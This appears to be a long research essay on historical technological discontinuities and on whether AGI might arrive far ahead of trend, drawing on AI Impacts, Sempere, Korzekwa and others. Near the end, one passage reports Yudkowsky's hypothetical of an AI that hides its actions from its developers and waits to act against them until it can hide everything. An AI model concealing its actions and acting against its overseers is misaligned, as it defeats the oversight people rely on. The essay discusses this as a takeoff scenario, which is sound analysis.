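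His main worry was that the entries on the list were not comparable. Robotics is a huge field containing many technologies, any of which might jump, while condoms are a single product. Even if jumps were very rare, most broad fields might contain one. The rate of jumps for a specific technology would then be well below the rate for a field.

Korzekwa thought it plausible to treat AI as a broad field, in which case the higher rate would apply. But he doubted that this approach suited people worried about safety, because many jumps in a broad field don't matter to them. He suggested that a sudden advance in predicting geopolitics might be cause for alarm, but one in diagnosing cancer would not.

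Sempere later divided the 50 technologies in his data into broad and narrow ones. His percentages correspond to big discontinuities in 5 of 21 broad fields and 7 of 29 narrow ones, or 24% of each group. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common in the broad fields (29%) than in the narrow ones (10%). The result doesn't support Korzekwa's worry about big jumps, but a difference of one or two technologies in either group would change the result. Sempere also suggested that breadth might matter less than it seems to, because a jump in one part of a large field moves the whole field only a little.

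The writer Gwern Branwen objected to surveys of this kind, arguing that a researcher with enough archives, hindsight and variables to choose from can make almost any development look continuous. The Industrial Revolution was continuous in this sense, and so was the spread of the coronavirus, since the number of cases followed a smooth curve. He thought it would be more useful to ask whether a development's effects were sudden for the other large groups that had to make decisions about them. For example, he asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs.

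Sempere answered that he had not explained jumps away like this. For example, he counted radar, even though it improved gradually over several versions during the Second World War, because the whole development was so fast. Radar also had the kind of effect Branwen had in mind, since it made German submarines much less effective. Sempere argued that if hindsight does hide jumps, 12 out of 50 is a minimum.

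Branwen is right that people can still be surprised even if discontinuities are rare. But his point is about whether people were following the technology, and the Aztecs would have been just as shocked by ships that had improved steadily for three centuries. The surveys can still show whether somebody who did follow the trend would have had a warning. In most of AI Impacts' trends, they would have had one for at least most of the progress.

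### How well past costs predict later ones

Academic researchers have tested this directly through hindcasting. They use the early part of a technology's record to forecast the rest, then compare the forecast with the real figures.

The most thorough test of this kind is by Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?* They started with the unit costs of 66 technologies, dropped 13 that showed no clear improvement, and made 6,391 forecasts for the other 53, looking up to 20 years ahead. Each forecast starts from the latest cost and assumes that the average yearly percentage change over the past five years will continue.

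If costs fall at a steady average rate with random good and bad years, the errors should grow in a predictable way. For a forecast *τ* years ahead based on *m* past changes, the average squared error is proportional to

*τ* + *τ*² / *m*.

The first term comes from the random shocks, which add up over time. The second comes from getting the average rate slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five past changes, the formula gives 30 for a forecast ten years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it nearly doubles between ten and twenty years.

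Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors grew with how far ahead the forecast looked, much as the model predicts. The average squared error was about twice as large as in the simplest version of the model, because good years tend to follow good years and bad years bad ones. Once they allowed for that, a single formula described the errors of all 53 technologies reasonably well. The data contain several clear breaks in trend, but too few and too small to make forecasting fail. There was also little sign of heavy tails, meaning extreme errors that are far more common than a bell curve predicts.

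The errors are still large in practical terms. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Farmer and Lafond's formula gives a typical error of about a factor of two in either direction for a ten-year forecast of their price based on 33 years of data.

Their results also imply, although they didn't say so, that a technology whose cost falls by 10% a year should practically never have a ten-year discontinuity if the random changes don't have heavy tails. Technologies that improve faster are more erratic. At 10% a year, the usual random change in a year is slightly less than one year's worth of progress, so a ten-year discontinuity would be about ten times the usual change.

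AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of that size, and the results differ mostly because the studies looked at different kinds of trends. Farmer and Lafond took whatever cost data they could find, and 39 of their 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, such as polystyrene and aluminium. AI Impacts looked for suspected jumps in record-breaking devices. A record is set by the single best ship or gun, while a cost series usually describes ordinary production, in which one exceptional factory makes little difference. Cost is also close to a measure of a technology's overall value, and AI Impacts found no discontinuities in the three trends of that kind it examined.

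Other studies have also found that costs are fairly predictable. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies. The most accurate was Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. A generalised form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes the 2013 paper's estimate that the square root of the forecast error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grew linearly, typically by 2.5% for each further year ahead.

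*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws, one based on time and the other on cumulative production, missed in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases. When a technology departed from its trend over time, knowing its cumulative production was usually little help.

The spread of technologies also looks regular. *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The paper's model could typically forecast adoption to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual use. All 120 technologies had succeeded, however, so the study doesn't show how to recognise a successful technology in advance.

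Experts have often done worse than these simple rules. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison in which forecasts based on past production beat expert judgement on the cost of energy technologies. Many projections for solar panels and batteries have been too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*. Forecasts for nuclear power were too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond note that for decades, forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Solar panels therefore surprised forecasters while staying close to their trend, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

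Cost studies help little with a machine that doesn't work yet. They extrapolate from a record of costs, so they begin only after a technology has arrived in some usable form. The slow-start argument is about the moment of arrival, which they leave out. Even after that, costs in the first years are hard to forecast. *The structure of technological learning* looked at equipment that makes hydrogen from water and found that equally defensible models gave materially different cost forecasts, even with the same assumed rate of learning. Cost studies are more informative about a technology that people already sell and improve every year.

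### Steps and waits

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) examined 25 technologies in six markets, with a combined 804 years of data. It proposed a model called Step And Wait, in which performance stays flat, rises suddenly and then stays flat again. The model predicted later performance better than the smooth curves in the comparison, including Moore's law and several S-shaped curves. Moore's law didn't hold for every technology even within a single market.

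The study also comes closer than the others to testing the slow-start argument. Technologies whose improvements had been far apart on average went on to improve in large steps. Sood and colleagues had expected this because companies that wait longer have more time to develop a better product, and because research without a shared direction produces improvements less often. They also found that technologies with many earlier steps tended to have smaller steps and shorter gaps between them.

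A large step after a long wait isn't necessarily a discontinuity, because it may only return a stalled technology to its long-run trend. Progress can be very uneven from year to year and still be predictable over decades. This would help explain why a model of sudden steps can perform best in one study while one that assumes steady rates does well in another.

The waits in this study also differ from those in the slow-start argument, because they are gaps between improvements to technologies that already worked, such as computer monitors and magnetic storage. Inventors who spend centuries failing to build a useful calculator are waiting for the first step, and a model based on the size of earlier steps can't predict how big the first one will be.

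## Whether long difficulty comes before a jump

The slow-start argument depends on the pattern that Sood and colleagues found, large steps after long waits, also holding for technologies that don't work yet. Examples of inventors who struggled for years and then leapt ahead can't establish this by themselves. A fair test must also count inventors who struggled and then improved slowly, who succeeded quickly, or who never succeeded.

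| History | Case | Main period of effort | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long struggle, then a jump | Transatlantic telegraph | 1830s to 1866 | 2,085 years in 1858, then 1,335 in 1866 |
| | Non-stop transatlantic flight | 1903 to 1919, after centuries of attempts to fly | About 350 years |
| Long struggle, gradual gain | Steam engine | 1690s to about 1800 | None measured |
| | Speech recognition | 1952 to about 2011 | None measured |
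| | Machine translation | 1954 to about 2016 | None measured |
| | Contact lenses | 1888 to the 1980s | None measured |
| Short effort, then a jump | Nuclear weapons | 1938 to 1945 | About 7,000 years |
| | High-temperature superconductor | 1986 to 1987 | 140 years |
| Long struggle, no success | Perpetual motion | Since about 750 | – |
| | Practical flying cars | Since at least 1926 | – |

The jump sizes come from AI Impacts. Nobody seems to have calculated jump sizes for the gradual cases, which are classed as gradual only because their histories show many modest improvements and no obvious leap. Every row also depends on a judgment about when the effort began, and several cases could reasonably belong in another group.

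### The Atlantic cable and the Atlantic flight

Electric telegraphs date from the 1830s, but until 1858 the fastest message from New York to London went by ship and took over a week. The American businessman Cyrus Field seems to have led all five attempts to lay a cable across the ocean. The 1858 cable worked for a few weeks, and a permanent one followed in 1866. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* counts both as discontinuities, each equal to more than a thousand years of progress at past rates.

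Most of the eight years between the two cables apparently went to finding support, and the last year to replacing a cable that had broken and sunk more than a thousand miles out. Grace thinks Field's persistence may have made fast transatlantic messages possible years earlier, but doubts that it much affected the size of either jump. The size came from how much faster electricity is than ships. Even a very poor cable could deliver a short message within hours, so the jump would have been enormous whether the first attempt succeeded or the fifth.

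The telegraph also counts as a jump only on a narrow metric. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplied the amount of information a system could carry by the distance it could carry it, and found no likely discontinuity of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts has since noted that the page contains errors, but expects the conclusion to hold. The telegraph is also a weak example of long difficulty, since the first cable came only about 23 years after the telegraph itself.

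The aeroplane is better evidence for the slow-start argument. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, roughly four times as fast as the record-holding ocean liner. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* puts the flight 351 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Grace attributes this jump to range. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners averaged by 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the liners. But it could fly just a few hundred feet, and the crossing is at least 1,600 miles. For the next 16 years aeroplanes got faster without affecting the transatlantic record, and the whole gain appeared at once when their range became long enough.

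In this case waiting did make the jump bigger. The same could happen with any machine that one weakness keeps out of use while its other qualities improve. But the jump grew during the 16 years after the Wright brothers' flight, when aeroplanes already worked and anyone could measure their speed, not during the centuries of failed attempts to fly before 1903.

### Steam, speech, translation and contact lenses

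Thomas Savery built a steam pump in 1698, and Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. According to Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, it took more than 50 years for factories to use steam engines widely and about a century for engines to power ships and locomotives. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill. For a time, the best way to run a factory on steam was to have the engine pump water upstream to drive a water wheel. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, and farmers still ploughed with horses 200 years after Newcomen built his engine.

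Steam looks less gradual if we consider only its first use. At a coal mine in north-east England in 1742, a horse-driven pump raised about 67,000 gallons of water for 24 shillings, while a Newcomen engine raised more than 250,000 for 20 shillings' worth of coal. Leaving aside the cost of building it, the engine pumped about four and a half times as much water per shilling. If horse-driven pumping had been getting 1% cheaper each year, that gain would equal about 150 years of progress. The true earlier rate is unknown, so this is not a measured discontinuity, but it shows that steam might have jumped at coal mines, where fuel was cheap, and still spread slowly everywhere else.

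The length of the difficult period is also open to dispute. Sempere (2020) starts the history of the steam engine at about AD 100 in *Added techprior database*, the data behind his survey of 50 technologies. The starting point is presumably a steam-powered toy from the Roman world. *Why wasn't the steam engine invented earlier?* argues that the toy was not a step towards the engine, because it used the expansive force of steam. Savery's engine, by contrast, first sucked water up a pipe, and only then used heat to drive it higher. If the effort began with the pumps of the late seventeenth century, it took decades, not 1,600 years, to produce something useful.

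Speech recognition has a clearer starting point, a 1952 machine at Bell Labs that recognised spoken digits. In 1962 IBM demonstrated a machine that recognised 16 words, and by 1976 a system at Carnegie Mellon University recognised 1,011. The first commercial dictation program, in 1990, required a pause after every word. IBM sold a product for continuous speech in 1996, and Apple introduced its voice assistant Siri in 2011.

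Even this history contains an apparent jump in vocabulary size. Vocabulary grew from 10 digits to 16 words in ten years, or almost 5% a year. At that rate, reaching 1,011 words would have taken another 88 years, but it took 14, so the 1976 system was about 74 years early. AI Impacts would hardly call this jump robust, because there are only two earlier data points and they come from different laboratories. Vocabulary is also only one feature of a system, and a system that knows a thousand words but often mishears them isn't much use.

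Accuracy is closer to what users need, and steady gains in it can feel sudden to them. Suppose a transcription system gets each word right independently of the others. At 55% accuracy, it transcribes a ten-word sentence perfectly about once in 400 attempts. At 75%, it does so about once in 18, and at 95%, about 60% of the time. Both gains are 20 percentage points, but only the second makes the product usable.

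Machine translation took longer than its builders expected. In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM translated a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences using a 250-word vocabulary, and predicted that the problem would be solved within three to five years. Enthusiasm had collapsed by 1966. From 1977 a Canadian system translated about 80,000 words of weather forecasts a day, but this was a narrow task with predictable sentences. General translation became good gradually, with a marked improvement around 2016, when Google switched to neural networks.

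Contact lenses show the same slow accumulation of improvements outside computing, with no particular year in which they became good. Leonardo da Vinci described a related idea in 1508. A German ophthalmologist fitted the first glass lenses in 1888, but people could wear them for only a couple of hours at a time. Plastic lenses arrived in 1939, and smaller ones that people could wear for up to 16 hours arrived in 1949. Soft lenses and materials that let oxygen through followed in the 1970s and 1980s.

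### Bombs and superconductors

Nuclear weapons had the largest jump in the table after one of the shortest efforts. Scientists first achieved fission in 1938, most physicists came to believe a bomb was possible from about 1939, and the United States used two in 1945. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* points out that nobody had previously considered and rejected investing in such a weapon.

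In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) proposes an explanation with two parts. The first is that nuclear reactions typically release about 100,000 times as much energy as chemical ones for the same weight of material. That alone doesn't guarantee a jump, because a crude device might capture very little of the energy. For example, the first jet-powered cars to beat the speed record were only slightly faster than the cars before them, although jet engines were capable of much more. The second part is that a nuclear bomb needs a critical mass, which is enough material packed closely enough for the chain reaction to sustain itself. With less than that there is no nuclear explosion, so there was no easy way to build a bomb just slightly better than TNT.

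A commenter on Grace's article objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. Plutonium from ordinary reactors can start reacting too early and blow the bomb apart before it releases much energy, and the American Davy Crockett weapon had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that the Davy Crockett was also small, so it may still have released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

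If Grace is right, the length of the effort made no difference to the jump. If people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons each year, they would have had no nuclear weapons for a long time and then suddenly very powerful ones. That history would have seemed to support the slow-start argument, but the physics would have caused the jump, as it did in 1945.

The jump may also disappear when explosives are compared by cost. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that each additional bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, while TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton. Spreading the cost of the whole programme over the nine bombs built by then raises the nuclear figure to $111,000. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* finds that the manufacturing costs of nuclear and conventional explosives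 were comparable during the war, but that by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 bombs, nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths.

The superconductor is harder to classify. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1986 researchers raised the highest such temperature from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to less than 30. In 1986 they found that a ceramic superconducted at 35 K, and in 1987 a related ceramic reached 93 K. At the old rate of 0.41 K a year, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the second discovery 140 years early:

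(93 − 35) / 0.41 − 1 ≈ 140.

The table lists this case as a short effort because researchers had been working on these ceramics for only about a year. But the search for warmer superconductors had gone on since 1911. That is 76 years, more than three times as long as the wait for an Atlantic cable. Counting from 1911 would move the case to the group with a long struggle and a jump, which would then have three cases and leave only one in the short-effort group. The table therefore has too few cases to show which kind of history is more common.

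### First versions that barely worked

While investigating candidates for AI Impacts' collection, Korzekwa (2022) found that the first version of a major invention usually had little or no practical value (*Observed patterns around major technological advancements*). The strongest form of the slow-start argument predicts nearly the opposite, that the first working version of a difficult technology will be far better than what it replaces.

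The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed in Ireland. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin didn't produce enough to save the first patient, and the first laser made a spot too dim to photograph for publication.

The 1858 cable put communication two thousand years ahead of its trend, but it worked very poorly. Its signals were so weak that operators had to confirm and repeat them. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) reports that President James Buchanan's 149-word reply to Queen Victoria took 10 hours to send. One engineer thought a higher voltage would help, but it ruined the insulation after about 400 messages. The cable failed completely within three weeks, according to Korzekwa, or within six, according to AI Impacts' history of message speed.

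Korzekwa suggests that first versions are poor because inventors take the easiest route to a milestone. Engineers adapting a wartime bomber to cross an ocean need range above all, so they give up other useful abilities, such as carrying bombs. Theodore Maiman was the first to build a laser partly because his rivals were working on more practical designs, which were harder to get right. Inventors also learn things from building a crude version that they need to know to build a good one.

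Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them, had to produce something usable quickly and in secret, and its materials were too scarce to waste on demonstrations. Korzekwa thinks that without these pressures, scientists would probably have first built a test device that was most likely useless as a weapon. This adds an economic reason to Grace's physical one, because expensive materials discourage people from building a poor version first, even when they could.

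Korzekwa also found that progress often sped up before a major invention. Explosives produced bright flashes nearly two decades before the laser, and doctors had a drug against infections, known as the "magic bullet", before they had penicillin. These earlier advances often shrank or eliminated the jump that AI Impacts had expected to find. Progress usually sped up again after the invention. The intensity of artificial light doubled about every ten years from 1800 to 1945, but every six months for more than 15 years after the invention of the laser in 1960. Major inventions therefore did not usually come right after a long period without progress, though the smaller advances often did.

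These patterns are impressions rather than measurements, and Korzekwa estimated a 50% chance that at least one of them was mostly wrong. Korzekwa drew most of the examples from technologies that people had suggested as possible jumps. If anything, this should have favoured inventions with impressive first versions, so it is more notable that the first versions were poor.

Sempere's data, which he compiled without looking for jumps, support the same conclusion. He thought 32of the technologies had or might have had a discontinuity, and judged that it came at the technology's beginning in only five cases: cycling, nuclear technology, spaceflight, multitrack sound recording and the polymerase chain reaction. In the other 27, it came after people already had some version of the technology.

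For AI, Korzekwa's patterns would mean that important new abilities first appear in generally poor systems, which then improve very quickly. But the bomb suggests that a government spending many billions on a single project might produce a first version that is already dangerous or strategically valuable.

### Theory before or after building

The bomb and the steam engine may also differ because of how much their builders understood. Physicists knew the weights of the relevant atoms and could measure the energy that fission released, so they could calculate how powerful a bomb might be before anybody built one. They also had a good idea of how much a bomb would improve with purer uranium. On this view, the first bombs came close to the physical limit because physicists had worked out the theory beforehand.

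Steam engineers, by contrast, built engines before the theory existed. When James Watt began improving Newcomen's engine in the 1760s, estimates of how much water expands as it turns to steam ranged from 2,000 to 14,000 times. Watt measured about 1,850, fairly close to the modern figure of about 1,700. Sadi Carnot did not work out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine until 1824, 126 years after Savery's pump. Savery and Newcomen had to rely mostly on trial and error, and their engines wasted most of their fuel.

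If this explanation is right, a long struggle would be evidence against a jump, which undermines the slow-start argument. Builders with a good theory should quickly produce a powerful first version, while builders without a theory should struggle for a long time and end up with a weak one.

But the contrast is less sharp than it sounds. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) reports that the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight in 1945 and 5 million times by 1960. Complete fission of uranium would release about 17.5 million times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, so the first bombs delivered about one four-thousandth of that. This comparison is harsh, because most of the bombs' weight wasn't nuclear fuel. Still, they were close to the physical limit only in the loose sense that they worked about as well as their designers could hope with the materials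 they had.

The theory behind the bomb wasn't complete either. Korzekwa notes that the project's scientists varied widely in their estimates of its power, and some expected it to fail. Steam engineers, meanwhile, had some theory to work with. Watt's major improvement was a separate chamber for condensing the steam, so the main cylinder no longer had to cool down on every stroke. His friend Joseph Black had studied how much heat it takes to boil water, although accounts differ on how far Watt relied on Black's results.

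Good theory may make a first version more likely to work well, but superconductors show that a jump can happen without it. The accepted theory, from 1957, seemed to rule out superconductivity above about 30 K. *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of HTS* (Chu 2026) describes the discovery at 93 K as contrary to all theoretical predictions of the time. Researchers found the material by experiment, and the jump was large partly because they had been wrong about the limit.

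### How much a slow start should change a forecast

To use difficulty as a predictor, we need to know how common slow starts are among technologies that jumped and among those that didn't. As an illustration, suppose that 10% of technologies jump, that 80% of these had slow starts, and that 70% of the others did too. Out of 1,000 technologies, 80 would have a slow start and a jump, and 630 a slow start without one. The chance that a slow starter jumps is then

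80 / (80 + 630) ≈ 11%.

Slow starts were common among technologies that jumped (80%) and among the rest (70%), so learning that a technology had one raises the estimated chance of a jump only from 10% to about 11%. A list of slow starters that jumped is evidence only about the 80% figure. To raise the estimate to 50%, slow starts would have to be nine times as common among technologies that jumped as among the rest.

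Sempere's spreadsheet allows a rough test. Its date columns have only codes as labels, but one seems to give the first mention of each technology and another its first working version. The telephone's dates, for example, are 1667 and 1877. If we call a gap of more than 50 years a slow start, 5 of the 12 technologies with big discontinuities had one, as did 5 of the 13 technologies that have both dates and probably had no discontinuity.

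The shares are 42% and 38%, which would raise a 10% estimate to 10.7%. With a cut-off of 100 years instead of 50, they are 33% and 31%, so the result hardly changes. The data come from one person's reading of Wikipedia, and 25 technologies are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But slow starts would have to be far more common among the jumps to be strong evidence that a jump is coming, and there is no sign of that here.

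The five slow starters with big jumps are aviation, printing, spaceflight, aluminium and cars. Sempere judged that only spaceflight jumped at the beginning. The others already existed in some form and jumped later, as printing did with Gutenberg and cars did with Ford's cheaper production. Spaceflight is therefore the only one of the 12 big discontinuities where the first working version took a long time to build and was then far ahead.

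The waits don't show a typical delay either. Of the 11 waits for a first big jump in Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities*, four were shorter than 50 years and four were longer than 130. The 70 years people have worked on AI are therefore weak evidence about whether a jump is due.

### The failures people forget

People who argue from history mostly remember technologies that eventually worked, such as calculators and Go programs. When someone has to make a forecast, a technology that will succeed after a long struggle can look just like one that never will.

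Perpetual motion machines are the extreme case of long effort without success. Inventors have attempted them for well over a thousand years, and none can work, because a machine can't produce energy from nothing. Flying cars are physically possible, and builders have made prototypes since at least 1926. Companies have offered flying cars for sale, but noise, fuel use, regulation and the need for a pilot's licence have kept them from becoming ordinary transport. They count as a failure only provisionally, since somebody may still produce a practical one.

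Leaving out failures can make jumps look more common than they are. Suppose engineers work for decades on 100 difficult technologies. Ten succeed in a jump, 20 succeed gradually and 70 never become useful. Someone who remembers only the successes will conclude that a third of difficult technologies jump, when the true share is a tenth. The estimate will be even higher if gradual successes are easier to forget than jumps, as contact lenses are easier to forget than the atomic bomb.

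Sempere's list has this bias too, because Wikipedia's editors mostly write histories of technologies that exist. The test above left out perpetual motion and nanotechnology, two of the technologies he thought probably had no discontinuity, because they have a date of first mention but none for a working version. In 2020 he described nanotechnology as not having started. If we count both as slow starts without a jump, slow starts make up 7 of the 15 technologies in the no-discontinuity group, or 47%, which is a larger share than among the big jumps. The same calculation then lowers a 10% estimate to 9%.

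Forgotten failures matter less for AI than they did a few decades ago, because AI has already succeeded at a great deal of useful work. But forgotten gradual successes matter as much as ever. Speech recognition and machine translation are both branches of AI, and each took about 60 years of uneven improvement to become good.

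## Why a hard-to-build system might arrive far ahead, and the replies

There is little historical evidence that a long struggle to build a technology makes a jump more likely. AGI could still be an exception if something about how it works favours a jump, as physics did for the atomic bomb. AI Impacts reviewed the proposed mechanisms and found none convincing enough to raise its estimate above the very low base rate for technologies in general. It treats the question as open because many people who have thought about it disagree.

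A mechanism supports the slow-start argument only if it explains both why a technology is useless for a long time and why its first working version is far better than what it replaces. Several of the proposed mechanisms explain only why the technology is useless for so long.

### Algorithms that are nearly finished

Programs often do nothing useful until the last piece is in place. In *On Discontinuous and Fast Takeoff*, the blogger niplav (2024) argues that an algorithm that is 99% finished usually doesn't give even 1% of the benefit, because it doesn't work.

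Adding machines show how much one missing part can matter. A machine with everything except a carry mechanism gives the right answer only if no column adds up to more than 9. Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, so the machine would add two five-digit numbers correctly about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

Yudkowsky gives the example of the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a pile of uranium can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads to 0.999 others on average, a chain that starts with one neutron produces about 1,000 in total and dies out. If each leads to 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. Yudkowsky says the Chicago pile had a predecessor that almost worked, but that it existed only about an hour earlier.

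Such thresholds explain why a system takes a long time to build better than they explain why it would arrive far ahead. Pascal's calculator was useless until its carry mechanism worked, and even then it was slower than a clerk. The Chicago pile produced about half a watt on its first run. A finished algorithm's initial lead depends on how much better it is than the methods people already use.

A new method is sometimes much better than the one before it. A simple way to sort a million records is to compare every record with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A good method needs about 20 million, which makes it 25,000 times as fast, and there was no obvious halfway stage between the two. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who expects fairly gradual progress, said in 2018 that he knew of no jump of this kind with a significant economic effect, and that his view would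 change a lot if such jumps turned out to be common.

niplav also concedes that many surprising algorithms are impractical. The textbook method for multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and columns takes about *n*³ multiplications. Strassen's method takes about *n*^2.81, which saves a factor of less than four when *n* is 1,000, before counting its extra overheads. Mathematicians have since found methods with lower exponents, but programmers don't use them. Evidence on how well old chess algorithms perform on new hardware has also made niplav less confident that better algorithms will bring large gains.

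### Starting high on a metric that matters

Some features of a new technology start high, as the first aeroplane's width did, and AGI might start high on something important. AI Impacts relays several reasons for expecting this. AGI would be unusually new, so it might introduce metrics on which nobody had made progress before. A mature AGI would be far beyond present abilities, which suggests even a basic one might be impressive. Some people also think AGI can't exist in a version that works badly.

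People are a counterexample to that last claim, because they are generally intelligent but far from perfect, and reaching human level did not immediately take them much further. AI Impacts also knows of no tendency for technologies that later became important to start with larger jumps, though it hasn't specifically looked for one.

Its main reply is that a broader metric would jump too. For example, if AGI had a new ability that would revolutionise the economy, it would also suddenly improve people's ability to turn resources into profit, which they have measured for centuries.

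A jump is still possible on this view, since the atomic bomb was the first of its kind and still jumped far ahead of an existing trend. But the reply removes the reason for giving new kinds of technology a separate, higher base rate. If AGI starts high on anything important, its arrival will also be a discontinuity in a metric with a history, and large discontinuities in such metrics are rare.

AI Impacts would take the argument more seriously if someone found a technology that started high on an important metric without changing any broader metric, or showed that valuable technologies usually start high. Korzekwa's survey of first versions suggests that they usually start low.

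### Machines with one weak skill

A machine can take over a whole job only when it is good enough at everything the job requires. By the time its weakest skill reaches human level, its other skills may be far better than a person's. For example, self-driving cars might be much better than people at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere. Bicycle safety could improve suddenly when the cars become common.

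Suppose a job consists of ten tasks that each take a person an hour. A machine can do nine of them 100 times as fast but can't do the tenth. If an employer must give the whole job to either a person or the machine, the machine stays idle. Once it can do the tenth task at human speed, the time the job takes suddenly drops from 10 hours to about 1.1.

If the person and the machine can share the work, most of that jump disappears. The employer hands over each task as soon as the machine can do it, and the job shrinks to 9 hours, then 8, and eventually 1.1. The job gets no faster when the machine matches the person on the tenth task.

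AI Impacts relies mainly on this reply. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so navigation won't suddenly improve when cars drive themselves. It also argues that machines replace other processes all the time, so if this mechanism often caused large discontinuities, they would not be so rare.

Some abilities can't be shared, however. AI Impacts concedes that if a computer operates quickly but can't drive safely, there is no way to give its speed to a human driver. The transatlantic flight of 1919 is a historical example, since there was no way to give a ship the speed of an aeroplane.

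Sharing work between people and machines can also leave the largest speedup until last. If the machine in the example went straight from being unable to do the tenth task to doing it 100 times as fast as a person, the time for the whole job would fall from 1.1 hours to 6 minutes. Christiano expects a more gradual change, with people contributing only a little to a process by the time they leave it. Yudkowsky replied that this poorly describes how cars replaced horses or how people stopped being useful at Go. They disagree about how long a machine stays near human level on the last task it learns.

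### Thresholds of value

Steady technical progress can have sudden results. Boats may get slightly better every year, but a sailor can't reach the next island until one is good enough to make the trip. In Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, but its rise from 66 to 200, which also takes one year, transforms society.

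AI Impacts replies that people work harder to reach a threshold when they know a large reward lies beyond it. It imagines that guns now fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun would be 100 times as useful if its bullets travelled at just over 500. Buyers would then pay up to 100 times as much for the faster gun, so manufacturers would build it as soon as they could at nearly that price, rather than waiting until it was cheap.

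The table below adds invented prices to this example and assumes that, after the first fast gun, the price falls by 20% a year.

| | Old gun | First fast gun | Fast gun 21 years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet speed | 100 m/s | 500 m/s | 500 m/s |
| Usefulness | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Price | $100 | $10,000 | about $100 |
| Usefulness per $100 | 1 | 1 | about 100 |

If the record speed had been rising by 2 metres per second each year, the first fast gun would put it about 200 years ahead of trend. Cost-effectiveness would rise a hundredfold over 21 years without a jump, because manufacturers started so early.

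AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and doesn't know how well supported it is. Nuclear weapons fit it fairly well, since they jumped in explosive power per kilogram but not clearly in cost-effectiveness. The argument also requires manufacturers to know where the threshold is and to be able to reach it by spending more. Neither condition holds if they need an idea that nobody has had.

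There are also thresholds that no company would pay to reach early. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that wants to act against its developers. It has good reason to wait if it expects to hide only 95% of what it does, but good reason to act once it is sure of hiding everything. A small gain in its ability to hide could therefore move it from waiting to acting.

Regulation can also keep a partly successful technology from having much effect. Yudkowsky has said AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car, because governments can delay the car but not the disaster. In that case, economic figures could show little change until very late, even if the technology had improved smoothly.

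AGI might be special because the threshold it crosses is human ability. People do most of the world's intellectual work, so a machine that goes from slightly worse than them to slightly better might suddenly become far more valuable. AI Impacts replies that human ability varies widely and that machines overtake people at different times on different tasks, so there is no single threshold. AI Impacts would reconsider if the human range turned out to be very narrow on some important ability. Its reply is stronger for chess, where programs took decades to cross the range of human ability, than for programming, where they took only a few years.

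### Hardware waiting for an idea

Computers keep improving while researchers look for the right method. If they find it late, there may already be enough hardware to run it far above human level. This mechanism fits the slow-start argument best, because a longer wait makes the jump larger. If computing power for a given price grows by 40% a year, the first version has 29 times as much computing power after a ten-year delay and more than 800 times as much after a twenty-year delay.

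AI Impacts doubts that so much useful hardware would be sitting unused. If adding hardware greatly improved AI, developers would already be using as much as they could afford. They would find a sudden opportunity to use more only if something else, such as the algorithm, had abruptly improved first.

But heavy spending on hardware doesn't remove the effect of a better algorithm. If a laboratory needs 100,000 chips for its current method and finds a new one that does equally well with only 1,000, it could run the new method on all 100,000. The more hardware it has bought, the more it can immediately use for the new method.

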